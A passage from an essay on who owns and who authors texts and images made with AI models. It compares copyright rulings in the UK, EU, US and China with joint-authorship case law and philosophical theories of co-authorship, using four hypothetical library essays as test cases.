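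This is still only a proposal. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, complained in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which minister was in charge of the subject.

### Li v. Liu and the demand for evidence

China has no equivalent of section 9(3), so its courts have had to decide whether AI images meet the ordinary test of originality. The best-known case is *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023. Li Yunkai had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu Yuanchun then used the picture without asking him, to illustrate a poem.

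Li had used prompts to describe the woman and how she should appear, and settings to influence the layout and composition. After seeing a first result, he added prompts and changed settings until he was satisfied. The court regarded the prompts and settings as his own choices, and the adjustments as reflecting his aesthetic judgement. It acknowledged that he had not drawn the lines himself or told Stable Diffusion exactly how to draw them. But the program could not be an author, and its developers had played no part in designing this picture, so the court treated it as Li's tool. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

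Li and the man with the handshake logo both described what they wanted, looked at the result and asked for changes. Li's instructions were more specific, which explains some of the difference in outcome, but the two courts also viewed revision differently. The Beijing court saw evidence of Li's taste in the way he kept revising until the picture looked right. The Munich court did not consider this kind of revision enough when the AI still determined how each request was carried out.

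A later Chinese claimant had a stronger case because he had altered an AI image with editing software before two businesses used it. The UK government reports that both businesses had to compensate him.

Other claimants lost because they could not show how they had worked. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused to protect AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The claimant had no original record of the process and could not produce the same pictures again, so the court found no proof of individual choices in prompting and revising. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim that year from someone who offered only a later re-creation of the process. It expected claimants to explain what they had in mind, what they typed, and how they selected and changed the results.

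These decisions don't contradict *Li v. Liu*, since a court can accept that prompting may be creative and still want to see the prompts. But failing to reproduce a picture is poor evidence against authorship, because Painer could not have taken the same photograph twice either. An original log of the prompts and revisions is better evidence, because a court can see from it which features of the result the person asked for.

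### Steering without foreseeing

The man in Munich could not have predicted his logos, and his opponent argued that this counted against him. The court based its decision on who had made the design decisions. Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* argues that chance does not rule out authorship, and gives the example of the window that the painter Gerhard Richter designed for Cologne Cathedral. A computer calculated the arrangement of its 11,263 glass squares. Richter chose the 72 colours and how the patterns would mirror each other, and he changed squares by hand where chance had produced something like a number or a face. In 2025 an appeal court in Cologne treated the window as a protected work. Nobody in that case disputed this, so the ruling is weak authority, but it would be strange to say that the window had no author.

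In Europe, a person can be the author of something she guided but could not foresee, as long as her creative choices are recognisable in the result. *Li v. Liu* leads to a similar answer but accepts a wider range of choices. Under section 9(3), neither foresight nor creative choice matters. The U.S. Copyright Office is the strictest about prompts, because it requires the person to control how the model expresses an idea.

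The European approach usefully treats chance in AI output as it treats chance in photography, but it is harder to apply to text than to pictures. Richter's colours are visible in every square of the window, and a prompt asking for a red coat determines a visible feature of the picture. An instruction to mention the visitor numbers determines what a paragraph is about but hardly any of its words, and *Infopaq* locates a writer's creativity in the words. A person might therefore have to steer a text much more closely than an image to become its author. It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would extend *Li v. Liu* to an essay that a model wrote from a person's notes.

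These are the likely owners of the four library essays, although no court has ruled on a text quite like the last three:

| Essay | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected draft | nurse | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| Supplied points | librarian, for phrases of his that survive | librarian, probably only for phrases of his that survive | librarian, perhaps for the whole essay | librarian, perhaps for the whole essay |
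| Picked output | nobody | nobody | shopkeeper, if section 9(3) works | probably nobody |
| Alternating draft | teacher, for her own sentences, creative changes and probably the arrangement | teacher, for her own parts, and for the whole if her choices dominate it | as in the European Union | teacher, perhaps for the whole essay if she can prove her part |

For the *supplied points*, much depends on whether judges count choices about content. The librarian's fourteen notes shaped the essay more closely than the Munich prompts shaped the logos. A Chinese court might find that enough for authorship, and he could offer the notes as evidence. A German court would probably treat the notes as detailed instructions to a writer, which would not make him the author. In Britain he could argue that he is the author in the ordinary sense or, if that fails, that the essay has no human author and he made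 the arrangements for its creation.

The three jurisdictions differ most on the *picked output*. German courts have said directly that picking an output is not enough for copyright, and even Li, in the Chinese case, did far more than type one line. But if the British government reads section 9(3) correctly, the shopkeeper owns the copyright in all 1,000 words for 50 years.

The teacher could have less protection in Britain than the shopkeeper. Section 9(3) applies only to a work without a human author, and the *alternating draft* has one. She owns what she wrote, but unless her choices shaped the essay as a whole, the sentences the model wrote may belong to nobody. A rival newspaper might then be free to print those sentences, while the shopkeeper could stop it from printing any of his.

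## Joint authorship in copyright law

In joint authorship, two or more contributors are authors of one work together, not of separate parts. If a teacher passed her essay back and forth with a neighbour instead of a language model, the two might well own all of it together, and neither would have to prove who wrote which sentence.

In the United States, joint authors own equal shares of the work unless they agree otherwise, even if one did far more of the writing. Either can publish it without asking the other, but must share the profits. Someone who wrote one scene could end up owning half of a play, so American judges have made it hard to qualify as a joint author.

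### What American courts require

The Copyright Act defines a joint work as one that two or more authors prepare intending to merge their contributions into "inseparable or interdependent parts of a unitary whole". Interdependent parts have some meaning alone, like the words and music of a song. Inseparable parts have little or no meaning alone, which is often true of contributions to a single text.

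The leading case concerns a play about the comedian Jackie "Moms" Mabley, which the actress Clarice Taylor persuaded the playwright Alice Childress to write in 1986. Taylor gave Childress her interviews and research, suggested a Harlem street scene and a piano player called Luther, and talked to her regularly while she wrote. Childress worked out the structure and wrote the dialogue in six weeks. After they fell out, Taylor gave the script to another writer, who produced a new version. Childress sued, and Taylor argued that she was a joint author.

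Judge Newman (1991), in *Childress v. Taylor*, held that every joint author must contribute copyrightable material, which rules out someone who contributes only ideas or facts. He was uneasy about this because one person who has an idea and puts it into words gets a copyright, and he could not see why the result was worth less if the idea and the words came from two people. He accepted the rule mainly because people with ideas can ask for a contract giving them a share of the copyright before disclosing those ideas.

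Some later judges took this to mean that each contribution must qualify for copyright by itself. Patry (2025) argues in *Joint Works and "Independently Copyrightable Contributions"* that they misread Newman, and that a joint author only has to contribute more than a trivial amount of expression. That reading suits prose better, since co-writers revise each other's sentences until their contributions can't be separated.

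Newman also required both people to regard themselves as joint authors. Otherwise, he said, an editor who added some good sentences to a manuscript could claim half the book. Asking whether each person would have accepted a shared credit is often useful. Nothing suggested that Childress would have let the play appear as "written by Alice Childress and Clarice Taylor". Newman conceded that this question doesn't help with ghostwriters, who expect no credit.

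A court on the West Coast added a further requirement, control over the work, in a case about Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. Jefri Aalmuhammed, who had made a documentary about Malcolm X, advised the star, Denzel Washington, on the set. He had evidence that he had also rewritten dialogue, created at least two scenes and directed actors. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, Judge Kleinfeld (2000) accepted for the purposes of the appeal that some of this was copyrightable, and that everyone had meant it to become part of one film. But he held that Aalmuhammed was not an author of the film because he had no control over it. Lee was free to ignore any changes Aalmuhammed recommended.

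Kleinfeld also looked for outward signs that the parties meant to share authorship, and asked whether the film's audience appeal came from both contributions in shares nobody could measure. He expected control to matter most in many cases. If a creative contribution were enough to make someone an author, he reasoned, the hairstylist would be one too, and directors would stop consulting experts for fear of losing sole ownership.

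The statutory definition doesn't mention control, and Hughes (2014), a professor who filed a brief with the same court, argued that the test rests on a misreading of the Act. Kleinfeld's worry is reasonable for a film with hundreds of contributors, but much less so for an essay by two people. He said himself that "author" is easy to apply to a pair working together with pen and ink.

### Why Taylor might have done better in London

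Under English law, people who contribute something other than words can more easily qualify as joint authors. For joint authorship, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires two or more authors to collaborate and their contributions to be "not distinct" from each other.

Nicholas Martin, a television writer, and Julia Kogan, an opera singer, lived together while he was drafting the screenplay for *Florence Foster Jenkins*, a film about a socialite who sang badly. Martin said that he "wrote every word" and that Kogan had provided musical facts, corrections and encouragement. Kogan agreed that he was the main writer, but said their ideas had "snowballed" until nobody could tell whose were whose. The trial judge found that Martin was the sole author. In *Martin v Kogan*, Floyd, Henderson and Jackson (2019) disagreed with the judge's approach and sent the case back for a retrial. In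 2021 the High Court held that Kogan was a joint author with a 20 percent share.

The appeal judges said it is "never enough" to ask who did the writing. Someone can infringe the copyright in a novel by taking its plot without using its words, so inventing the plot must be part of creating the novel. If one person devised the plot and another wrote it down, both would therefore be authors. The judges approved an earlier decision that a director who gave an architect detailed instructions for a house was joint owner of the copyright in the drawings. In their view, authors include people who "created, selected or gathered together the detailed concepts or emotions" that the words express.

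Joint authors must work together on a common design. Ezra Pound made drastic cuts to *The Waste Land*, but Floyd and colleagues explain that he isn't a joint author because he was helping T. S. Eliot as a friend and critic. A session musician who added a four-bar riff to a pop song did become a joint author.

In English law, people can be joint authors without thinking of themselves as such, even if one of them has the final say. The court credits that person for the extra work when it divides the copyright. Because shares can be unequal, a judge can recognise a minor contributor without awarding them half the copyright, which probably makes judges more generous to minor contributors.

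### Why a model cannot be the second author

If a model replaces the neighbour, the claim to joint authorship fails in both countries, even though the model contributed enough. It wrote many sentences of the *alternating draft*, and they would easily count as expression if a person had written them.

In the United States, a joint work needs at least two authors, and the human authorship requirement rules out the model. That alone decides the matter, but the model would also fail the other tests. The definition of a joint work requires the contributors to intend to merge their work. According to the law firm Bilzin Sumberg, the judges who ruled against Stephen Thaler cited this requirement as evidence that authors must be human, because machines lack minds and don't form intentions. Under *Childress*, the model would also have to regard itself as the teacher's co-author. A judge would hardly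 treat the sentence "we wrote this together," produced by a model on request, as proof of a shared intention. Under *Aalmuhammed*, the teacher had control because she could throw out anything the model wrote.

The English argument relies less on states of mind. The 1988 Act defines an author as "the person who creates" the work, so a joint work needs two people who create it. Each must also have made free and expressive choices, which European case law connects with an author's personality. The special rule for computer-generated works doesn't make the model an author, because it also treats a person as the author.

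Canada's copyright register lists an AI system as a co-author. In 2021 Ankit Sahni, a lawyer in New Delhi, registered *Suryast*, the van Gogh-style photograph that the U.S. Copyright Office later refused to register, naming himself and the RAGHAV painting app as its authors. The entry proves little because, as the law clinic CIPPIC points out, the Canadian system issues certificates automatically, without anyone checking authorship. India's copyright office also registered the work with both as authors, but later issued a notice of withdrawal.

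CIPPIC asked the Federal Court in 2024 to correct or remove the Canadian entry. Sahni replies that the app contributed by applying colours and brushstrokes, and that naming it honestly describes how the picture was made. He has a point about honesty, but a copyright register exists to record who holds rights, and the app can't hold any. The case was still undecided in July 2026, when Music Publishers Canada (2026) intervened to argue that only a human can be an author.

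### Sole author of what?

Ruling out the model leaves the teacher as the only author, but it doesn't settle whether she is the author of the whole essay or only of her own parts.

The teacher could use *Aalmuhammed* to claim the whole text, since Judge Kleinfeld looked for the person who superintended the entire work, and she did that here. But Kleinfeld used control to decide which of several people could claim a film, and one of them had written dialogue that could itself qualify for copyright. He did not hold that control makes unprotected material original. According to an article on Mondaq, the U.S. Copyright Office borrowed the idea of control from joint authorship cases, but only to argue that prompting is not enough for authorship.

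The sole author of a work may not own every part of it, even when all the contributors are people. Lynn Thomson, who helped Jonathan Larson with the musical *Rent*, failed to establish in *Thomson v. Larson* that she was a joint author. The judges left open whether she kept the copyright in the material she had contributed.

The English judges' remarks about adaptations seem a better guide. Someone who reworks another person's text can be the sole author of the new version, but its originality lies only in what they added. By analogy, the teacher could truthfully call herself the essay's sole author but be unable to stop anyone from copying the model's sentences. If a neighbour had written those sentences, the difficulty of separating the two contributions would be a reason to give them joint authorship of the whole essay. Because a model wrote them, that difficulty instead makes it harder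 for the teacher to prove which parts are hers.

### Ideas from one side and prose from the other

The best American precedent for the librarian in the *supplied points* case is a dispute over the comic book series *Spawn*. Its creator, Todd McFarlane, invited Neil Gaiman to write an issue. Gaiman introduced Count Cogliostro, an old man who seems drunk but turns out to know a great deal. Gaiman named the character and wrote his dialogue, and McFarlane drew him. When they later fought over the rights, McFarlane argued that Gaiman had contributed only an idea.

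In *Gaiman v. McFarlane* (2004), Judge Posner held that Gaiman and McFarlane jointly owned the comic-book character Cogliostro. He accepted the general rule that a joint author's contribution must be copyrightable by itself, so someone who only tells McFarlane that he needs "an old guy to move the story forward" gets no copyright. But comics usually combine the work of a writer, a penciller, an inker and a colourist. Denying copyright to all of them would be "peeling the onion until it disappeared", because each might contribute too little for a copyright even though the character they create together is clearly original.

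He also imagined two professors who produce an article together and both sign it. One has brilliant ideas but can't write, and the other writes well but has only commonplace ideas. Posner thought their plain intention to own the article jointly should be enough to make them joint authors, even though one contributed only ideas.

If a model replaces the professor who writes well, the result is the *supplied points* case. But the argument probably fails, because that professor is an author whose prose has copyright, and Posner was asking whether a colleague could share that copyright. The prose in the library essay has no legal author, so it has no copyright to share. Posner also relied on the intention of both professors, and only the librarian could have had such an intention.

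American law accepts that nobody owns wording a machine produced. The librarian could still object that a very creative essay should have an owner. Posner found it paradoxical for such a work to have none, but he was discussing the joint labour of people. Newman's advice to make a contract doesn't help either, because the librarian has nobody to ask for a share.

The precedent is also narrower than the professors suggest. Gaiman had written dialogue, so the court didn't have to decide whether ideas alone are enough for joint authorship. According to the law firm Amster Rothstein & Ebenstein, the same appeals court later described the case as an exception for works such as comics, where the creative process prevents the separate parts from qualifying for copyright on their own.

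In England, the librarian would do better to claim that he created the essay and the model only put it into words. *Martin v Kogan* supports him to the extent that it treats selecting and gathering detailed concepts as part of authorship. But the judges stressed that what counts as authorship depends heavily on the type of work. Characters and incidents are central to a screenplay, whereas his notes contained mostly facts and arguments, apart from the story of the neighbour who used the library's computers to apply for jobs.

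### Two people with one model

Suppose the librarian and the nurse had sat down together and taken turns prompting one model. No court seems to have decided such a case, but the existing tests are fairly easy to apply to the two people.

If two people typed only instructions to a language model, neither would be an author of the resulting essay in the United States, so they could not be its joint authors. At most, they would jointly own the prompts. If both wrote sentences that remained in the essay, and they regarded each other as co-authors, they would own those sentences in equal shares.

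*Gaiman* is more useful here because both contributors are people. If the nurse wrote some of the sentences, the librarian supplied the points and they both signed the essay, they would resemble Posner's professors, and the librarian might share the copyright in the nurse's sentences. The chat log could show who typed what, but not necessarily whether they meant to be co-authors. Kleinfeld considered a contract the best evidence of that intent, and a two-line email would probably be enough.

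An English judge would ask whether the nurse and the librarian had a common design. If they did, the judge could count their planning as well as their wording when dividing the copyright. If the nurse had found the librarian's finished essay and asked the model to improve it, the result would be an adaptation rather than a collaboration.

### Role, authority and intention

Biron and Cooper's *Authorship, Aesthetics and the Artworld* (2016) instead draws on institutional theories of art, which consider the "artworld" in which people produce a work as well as the author and the work itself. From these theories they take role, authority and intention as three components of authorship. They suggest reforms that would bring British and American law closer to how the arts understand authorship, while letting copyright keep its own benchmarks.

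These criteria sensibly make Eliot the sole author of *The Waste Land*, because Pound acted as a critic, Eliot could reject his cuts, and neither of them considered the poem a joint work. American judges already consider authority and intention, so the proposal would change the law less in the United States than in England, where neither is a separate requirement. English judges have refused to add conditions not in the statute, so Parliament would probably have to make the change.

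A more serious objection is that customs in the arts can be unfair to people with little power. If theatres habitually credit only the playwright, judges who follow theatrical custom will do the same, whatever the others contributed. In *Joint Authorship and Dramatic Works*, LaFrance (2022) observes that drama began as a highly collaborative form but became subject to increasingly narrow readings of joint authorship. Simone (2014) studied Wikipedia, Indigenous art, science and film in *Copyright and Collective Authorship*, and found that scholars and many judges already favoured a restrictive approach to limit the number of authors. A test based on authority could restrict joint authorship further.

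Another problem with applying the proposal to texts written with a model is that no settled custom defines the prompter's role. The three criteria would also barely distinguish the four library essays, since each resident signed as the writer, could publish or discard the essay, and intended it to appear as their own. A judge would still have to ask how much of each essay the resident contributed.

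## What philosophers say makes someone a co-author

Philosophers can ask who co-authored a work without also deciding how to divide the royalties. Many of their examples come from film, where hundreds of people contribute. A key grip, who rigs the equipment that holds the cameras and lights, does skilled work that the film needs, yet hardly anyone would call the grip its author. An account of co-authorship has to explain why, while still counting two novelists who write a book together as co-authors.

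All four accounts predate language models that can write an essay, so applying them to the library essays takes some interpretation. They largely agree that the model is not a co-author, but disagree more about how much of the essay the person authored.

### Author of a work *as* something

Most theories treat authorship as a relation between a person and a work. Mag Uidhir (2010), in *Minimal authorship (of sorts)*, adds a third element, a description of the work such as "poem", "film" or "essay". On his definition, someone is an author of a work as a poem if they are directly responsible, at least partly, for its being a poem. This means that their intentions helped give the work at least one of the features that make it a poem, and not in a trivial or accidental way. They must also be responsible for the particular way in which it is a poem. "Responsible" here refers to whose intentions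 shaped the work, not to who is accountable for its mistakes.

Who counts as an object's author depends on how the object is described, because one object can fit several descriptions. A calligrapher who copies out a friend's sonnet may be the author of the sheet as a piece of calligraphy, but she isn't the author of the sonnet.

Mag Uidhir uses the definition to distinguish producing a work together from authoring it together. In what he calls appropriation, a person uses something another person made as part of a new work. Elaine Sturtevant printed *Warhol Flowers* (1964) from a screen that Andy Warhol had used for his own *Flowers* series. Warhol's intentions had shaped the screen, but they played no part in her decision to make a new work out of it, so she is the print's only author.

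In a commission, the artist asks other people to make the work. Chuck Close's *Self-Portrait* (1995) is a silkscreen print in 80 colours. Three printers from the Brand X studio did the exhausting work of producing it with him, but Close alone determined the image, the colour system, the scale, the medium, the support and the size of the edition. The printers had intentions too, but according to Mag Uidhir these mattered only as a "proxy" for Close's. They deserve credit for the production, but Close is the sole author, however much work they did. Similarly, someone who correctly follows Sol LeWitt's instructions for a wall drawing has made a LeWitt, even if LeWitt never touched the wall.

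In a collaboration, both people's intentions shape the features of the work that matter, and what one person does depends on what the other does. The dependence can be mutual, as when two people write a song together. It can also be one-way, and Mag Uidhir suggests that this could help with cases where someone completes a dead novelist's manuscript. The second writer is an author of the finished novel only because the first one was, which makes the dead novelist the primary author.

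In *Complete Artworks without Authors*, Trogdon (2024) objects that an account of this kind leaves almost every artwork without an author. A comic is a comic partly because it has a place in a historical tradition and is not part of a slightly longer comic, and nobody thinks about such facts while drawing it. If a work has an author only when somebody intended each of these features, hardly any work has one. But Trogdon concedes that the account does not explicitly require this, and Mag Uidhir's 2010 definition requires only one feature.

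The answer also depends on knowing what makes a text an opinion piece, and I find this problem harder to dismiss.

Mag Uidhir accepts that a vague description leaves authorship vague too. The librarian who supplied fourteen points is directly responsible for the opinion piece if such a piece is essentially a position with reasons for it, but he is responsible for much less if it is essentially prose.

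A model cannot be an author on this account unless it has intentions. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) deny that it has any in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, and most philosophers who have applied theories of authorship to AI agree. The person can then be the sole author, as long as their intentions contributed enough to the text.

### Is the model like Close's printers?

The commission is an attractive precedent for people who write with a model, because Close remained the sole author even though others did most of the work. It fits the *corrected draft* well, because the nurse had made nearly every decision about her essay before the model corrected its grammar.

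It fits the *supplied points* case only in part. The librarian decided on the claims and the evidence, and the model carried out those decisions. But turning his notes into prose took many further decisions that he hadn't made, such as whether to open with the neighbour's job applications or the visitor numbers, and whether to sound angry or patient. Close's print reproduced one of his own paintings, so a printer unsure about a colour could check it against the painting. The librarian had no intended tone for the third paragraph, so the model could not act as his proxy in choosing one.

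In *Growing the Image*, Young and Terrone (2024) find the same gap in pictures made with Midjourney. They compare the prompter to a gardener, who sows, prunes and waits to see what comes up, rather than to a painter, who decides what goes where. They conclude that Midjourney is an artistic medium, not an agent or a tool, and that the user controls it skilfully but incompletely.

The comparison works less well for text. Young and Terrone point out that someone prompting for an image can't get a sunflower that fills exactly one third of the picture, but the teacher with the *alternating draft* could get exactly the sentence she wanted by typing it. Whether a writer is more like a gardener or a painter therefore depends on how much she chooses to rewrite. The librarian, who chose to rewrite nothing, is more like the gardener.

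A defender of the commission analogy could reply that artists often leave decisions to their assistants. Cross notes in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that Jeff Koons has called himself the "idea person" and relies on assistants to make his art. Some artists let their collaborators make many artistic choices and keep only the final decision about the completed work, much as the librarian seems to do.

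But on Mag Uidhir's account, an assistant given loose instructions starts to become a co-author if they make decisions that matter to what the work is and aren't just standing in for the artist. So the librarian can't point to the assistant's freedom and still treat the assistant as a mere printer. If a person had written the sentences for him, that person could reasonably claim a share of the authorship. When a model writes them, there is nobody to make that claim, but that doesn't make the model's decisions the librarian's.

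*The Death of the Legal Author* offers a possible way to close the gap.

The 2026 paper on whether a model can create law considers whether intention could be "borrowed" from the person who operates the system. That person acts intentionally, so the output would rest indirectly on a human intention, provided it was of the right kind. Borrowed intention is plausible for the existence of the essay and for the fourteen points, but much less plausible for the tone of the third paragraph, just as someone who intends to roll a die doesn't thereby intend to roll a four.

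The shopkeeper's *picked output* is even further from a commission, since he specified only a topic and a position. It resembles appropriation in that he took a finished text and put it to use, but Sturtevant made a new work whose point lay in where its parts came from, while the shopkeeper passed the essay off as an ordinary opinion piece. The word "curator" describes him rather well. *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on AI art, suggests it for someone who discovers an AI-generated text rather than creating it.

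### Shared intentions

Mag Uidhir starts with the work and asks whose intentions shaped it. Paisley Livingston, in *Art and Intention* (2005), focuses more on how the contributors' intentions relate to each other. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises the book, an author is an agent who intentionally makes an utterance to express or communicate something. Joint authors act on shared overall intentions, follow plans that mesh, and together make decisions, exercise control and take responsibility for the result.

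The idea of meshing plans comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Suppose two people each intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Bratman would say that they don't yet share an intention. Each must also intend their plans to fit together, because plans that fit only by luck don't make the activity cooperative.

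Livingston contrasts composers who write a song together with a film made by a succession of film-makers whom warring producers hire and fire. The James Bond spoof *Casino Royale* (1967) came close to this. Trogdon reports that it had seven directors and twelve screenwriters, and that the directors had instructions not to communicate with each other. The producer, Charles Feldman, said afterwards, "I lost control." Many people intended to make parts of the film, but it's hard to find an intention they shared for the whole.

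*Collective Authorship in Film* (Sellors 2007) also explains co-authorship through shared intention, but relies on John Searle's theory of it. Searle contrasts people in a park who all run to a shelter because it starts to rain with dancers who make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers have a "we-intention". He thinks a we-intention can't be built out of individual intentions, but still exists entirely within one person's mind, so a man who believes he is helping someone push a stalled car can have one even if he is hallucinating the other person.

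This may explain why writing with a model can feel like writing with a partner. By the twentieth turn the teacher might think "we're nearly there", and on Searle's theory that thought could express a real we-intention. But sharing an intention requires another agent, so her state of mind can't make the model a co-author.

Bratman's theory gives the model a better chance of counting as a co-author, because he explains intentions largely through their role in planning and coordination. A model can keep to an agreed outline for thirty turns and revise its own paragraphs to fit the teacher's. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such behaviour is not enough for the kind of agency that responsibility requires. On this view, the random draw that selects each token is not a choice, and the model's outputs are not its own commitments.

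The point about the random draw is sound but doesn't rule out intentions, since a model could have them for some other reason. The point about commitments is a stronger objection to counting the model as a co-author, because Livingston requires joint authors to take responsibility together. If the teacher's figures turn out to be wrong, she can't share the blame with the model. So on Livingston's account she is the sole author, even if we grant that the model has plans.

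The main difficulty with Bratman's account is that it requires each participant to intend the joint activity personally, and many large human collaborations don't look like that. In *We Did It*, Tollefsen and Bacharach (2010) argue that neither Bratman's theory nor Searle's adequately explains co-authorship, and that in some artistic collaborations the author seems to be the group itself rather than any set of individuals.

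### Joint commitment

Tollefsen and Bacharach want to distinguish co-authors from other contributors. They agree with Berys Gaut that films have many authors, but they think his account counts too many people as authors. Searle's theory may have a similar problem, since a key grip can sincerely think "we are making a film". They turn to Margaret Gilbert, who explains shared intention as a kind of commitment.

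Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", that is, to act as far as possible like a single agent who intends it. If Gina asks Harry whether they should go to the library that afternoon and he says "Sure", that is enough for them to share an intention to go. On Gilbert's view, neither needs a separate personal intention to go, but each owes it to the other to play their part and cannot cancel the plan alone.

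Tollefsen and Bacharach hold that co-authors must have a joint commitment to produce the work. Two novelists who agree to write a book together have one, but a grip who has agreed only to rig the lights for a film doesn't, even if the film needs the lights. Trogdon points out that this condition is necessary for collaborative authorship but doesn't fully define an author. We can use it to conclude that the teacher has no co-author, but not to decide whether she is the author of everything in the essay.

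The model fails this condition more clearly than any other. It can reply "Sure" when the teacher proposes writing the essay together, but she doesn't owe it anything as a result. She wrongs nobody if she closes the chat after the twelfth turn and finishes alone, whereas a neighbour who had written half the drafts could reasonably complain if she cut them out in the same way.

Gilbert's theory may be too demanding for people as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers find it implausible that nobody can withdraw from a shared activity unilaterally. Co-writers sometimes quit, and it would be odd to call this impossible rather than just inconsiderate. The theory fits even less well when the writers never had the chance to commit to each other.

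### The novel *Micro*

Michael Crichton had written a third of his thriller *Micro* when he died in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2011). Richard Preston finished it. The reviewer thought it "largely irrelevant" which third was Crichton's, because the whole novel read like the product of one machine.

Crichton and Preston could not have made a joint commitment to the finished novel or adjusted their plans to each other's, so theories that require either seem to imply that Crichton was not a co-author. Hick (2014), in *Authorship, Co-Authorship, and Multiple Authorship*, finds this hard to believe and proposes an account that doesn't require the writers to have worked together.

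For Hick, an author has ultimate responsibility for a work's form and content, which comes from the power to select and arrange its elements. He says a work with several authors can be multiply authored or co-authored. An encyclopedia is multiply authored, even if its writers jointly committed to produce it, because each entry is a separate unit and its writer takes responsibility only for that entry. An article that Hick writes with a colleague is co-authored, because nobody could remove one person's contribution and leave a unified whole. Each of them takes responsibility for the whole article, and they signal this by not saying who wrote what.

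*Micro* is an awkward example for this account. Crichton had no power over the finished book, since after he died Preston and the publisher could have rewritten any sentence in his third. It's hard to see how he could be responsible for an ending he never read. Killin, Bacharach and Tollefsen disputed Hick's treatment of the case, and he answered them in *The Co‐Author Is Dead; Long Live the Co‐Author* (2015). Mag Uidhir's one-way dependence seems to handle the case better, because it makes Crichton an author of the novel without requiring him to have controlled Preston's part. But the distinction between separable parts and a unified whole is useful whatever one thinks of *Micro*.

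Hick derives responsibility from the power to select and arrange. A language model selects and arranges words in the sense that its computation determines which ones appear and in what order. If that is enough, the model is an author. If it isn't, Hick must mean a power held by someone who can also be responsible for using it. The second reading excludes the model, and it is closer to what he says about taking responsibility for a work.

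Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, rejects responsibility as a condition for signing academic papers. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark treat AI outputs as the work of collectives, in which many contributors, possibly including the AI system, can be creators to different degrees. A theory of degrees describes the causes of a text more fully than a list of authors does, but it leaves open what follows from being, say, a 30 percent creator, particularly for a contributor that can't receive credit or answer a complaint.

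### The librarian and the teacher

In the *supplied points* case, Mag Uidhir's account makes the librarian the sole author of the essay as an argument against closing the library, because he chose its claims and evidence, but not as a piece of prose. Readers of a local newspaper probably care more about the argument, so the first description seems more natural. It would be much less natural if he had supplied fourteen points for a poem.

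Livingston's account probably makes him the sole author too, since he used the essay to communicate his own view and his notes were the plan for it. This is uncertain because he may have only adopted the utterance rather than *made* it. Tollefsen and Bacharach's condition implies only that he had no co-author. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) defends the authorship of people in roughly his position by comparing them to senior authors on scientific papers.

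The answer is less certain on Hick's account. The librarian had the power to change every sentence but didn't use it. If having the power is enough, he is responsible for the form as well as the content, and so is the author of the whole essay. But the shopkeeper had the same power over the *picked output*, so he would be the author of that. To avoid this result, Hick would have to require that an author do some of the selecting and arranging. The librarian could then claim the content, but his claim to the form would be weak.

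The teacher has a stronger claim to authorship on every account that applies to her. Her intentions shaped both the argument and the prose of the *alternating draft*. The central argument began with the model, but she recognised its value, developed it and cut it down, so on Mag Uidhir's definition she is directly responsible for it, at least in part. She meant the essay to express her view, as Livingston requires. On Hick's account it doesn't matter that she can no longer say which sentences were hers, because that is normal in a unified text and she took responsibility for all of it when she approved it.

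Copyright law treats her in nearly the opposite way, because she owns only the parts she can show are hers. The two approaches differ because judges need to decide which words a rival may copy, while Hick wants to know who is responsible for the text.

The accounts differ more sharply if we replace the model with a person. A neighbour who had taken the model's thirty turns, shared the teacher's aim and agreed to see the essay through would be her co-author on all four accounts. A neighbour who had written up the librarian's notes as a favour is a harder case. Hick would probably call him a co-author, because the result is a unified whole and he gave it its form. Mag Uidhir's answer would depend on whether prose is part of what makes something an opinion piece. Tollefsen and Bacharach's answer would depend on whether the two had committed themselves to writing the piece together or the neighbour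 had only agreed to write up the notes.

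## Whether part of a co-written text has no author

If a neighbour had written up the librarian's notes, a reader puzzled by the third paragraph could have asked the neighbour what he meant. When a model writes the paragraph, the only person to ask is the librarian, who didn't write it. Some philosophers conclude that such a passage has no author, at least until somebody does something that makes them its author.

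### The conservative view

Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that ChatGPT isn't the author of its texts, a position they call conservative. Their reason is that being an author involves having certain beliefs, intentions and responsibilities, and ChatGPT has none of these.

The premise about authorship rests partly on a description of ordinary writing. Writers normally know that they are writing and what they are writing about. Their text is about something, and the words are their own. The last condition comes from the medieval theologian Bonaventure, who distinguished an author from a scribe, who copies a text, a compiler, who assembles other people's passages, and a commentator, who adds his own words to someone else's.

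The premise also rests on how people use an author's name. They use it to assign credit, rights and accountability, to track how often someone is right, and to judge how seriously to take a text. A declaration of war, for example, means more from a president than from a child. When ChatGPT produces a text, there is no one whose name could serve these purposes.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues give several arguments for the premise about ChatGPT. Computer scientists can explain its behaviour as calculating likely next words, so we need not suppose that it believes or intends anything. It has no senses, and its sentence "some apples are red" doesn't depend on any contact with apples. It also can't perform speech acts, which are things people do by saying something, such as promising or asserting. On the philosopher William Alston's account, a person asserts a claim by presenting it explicitly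 and taking responsibility for its truth, which means being open to blame if it is false. On this account, ChatGPT did not assert anything when it produced the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam".

One objection is that people do call ChatGPT an author. A teacher might tell a student, "You weren't the author of the essay, ChatGPT was." Van Woudenberg and colleagues reply that the teacher is speaking loosely, like someone who says that an automatic door "knew I was there". The teacher could just as well say that the student used ChatGPT to generate the essay.

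### What depends on the machine

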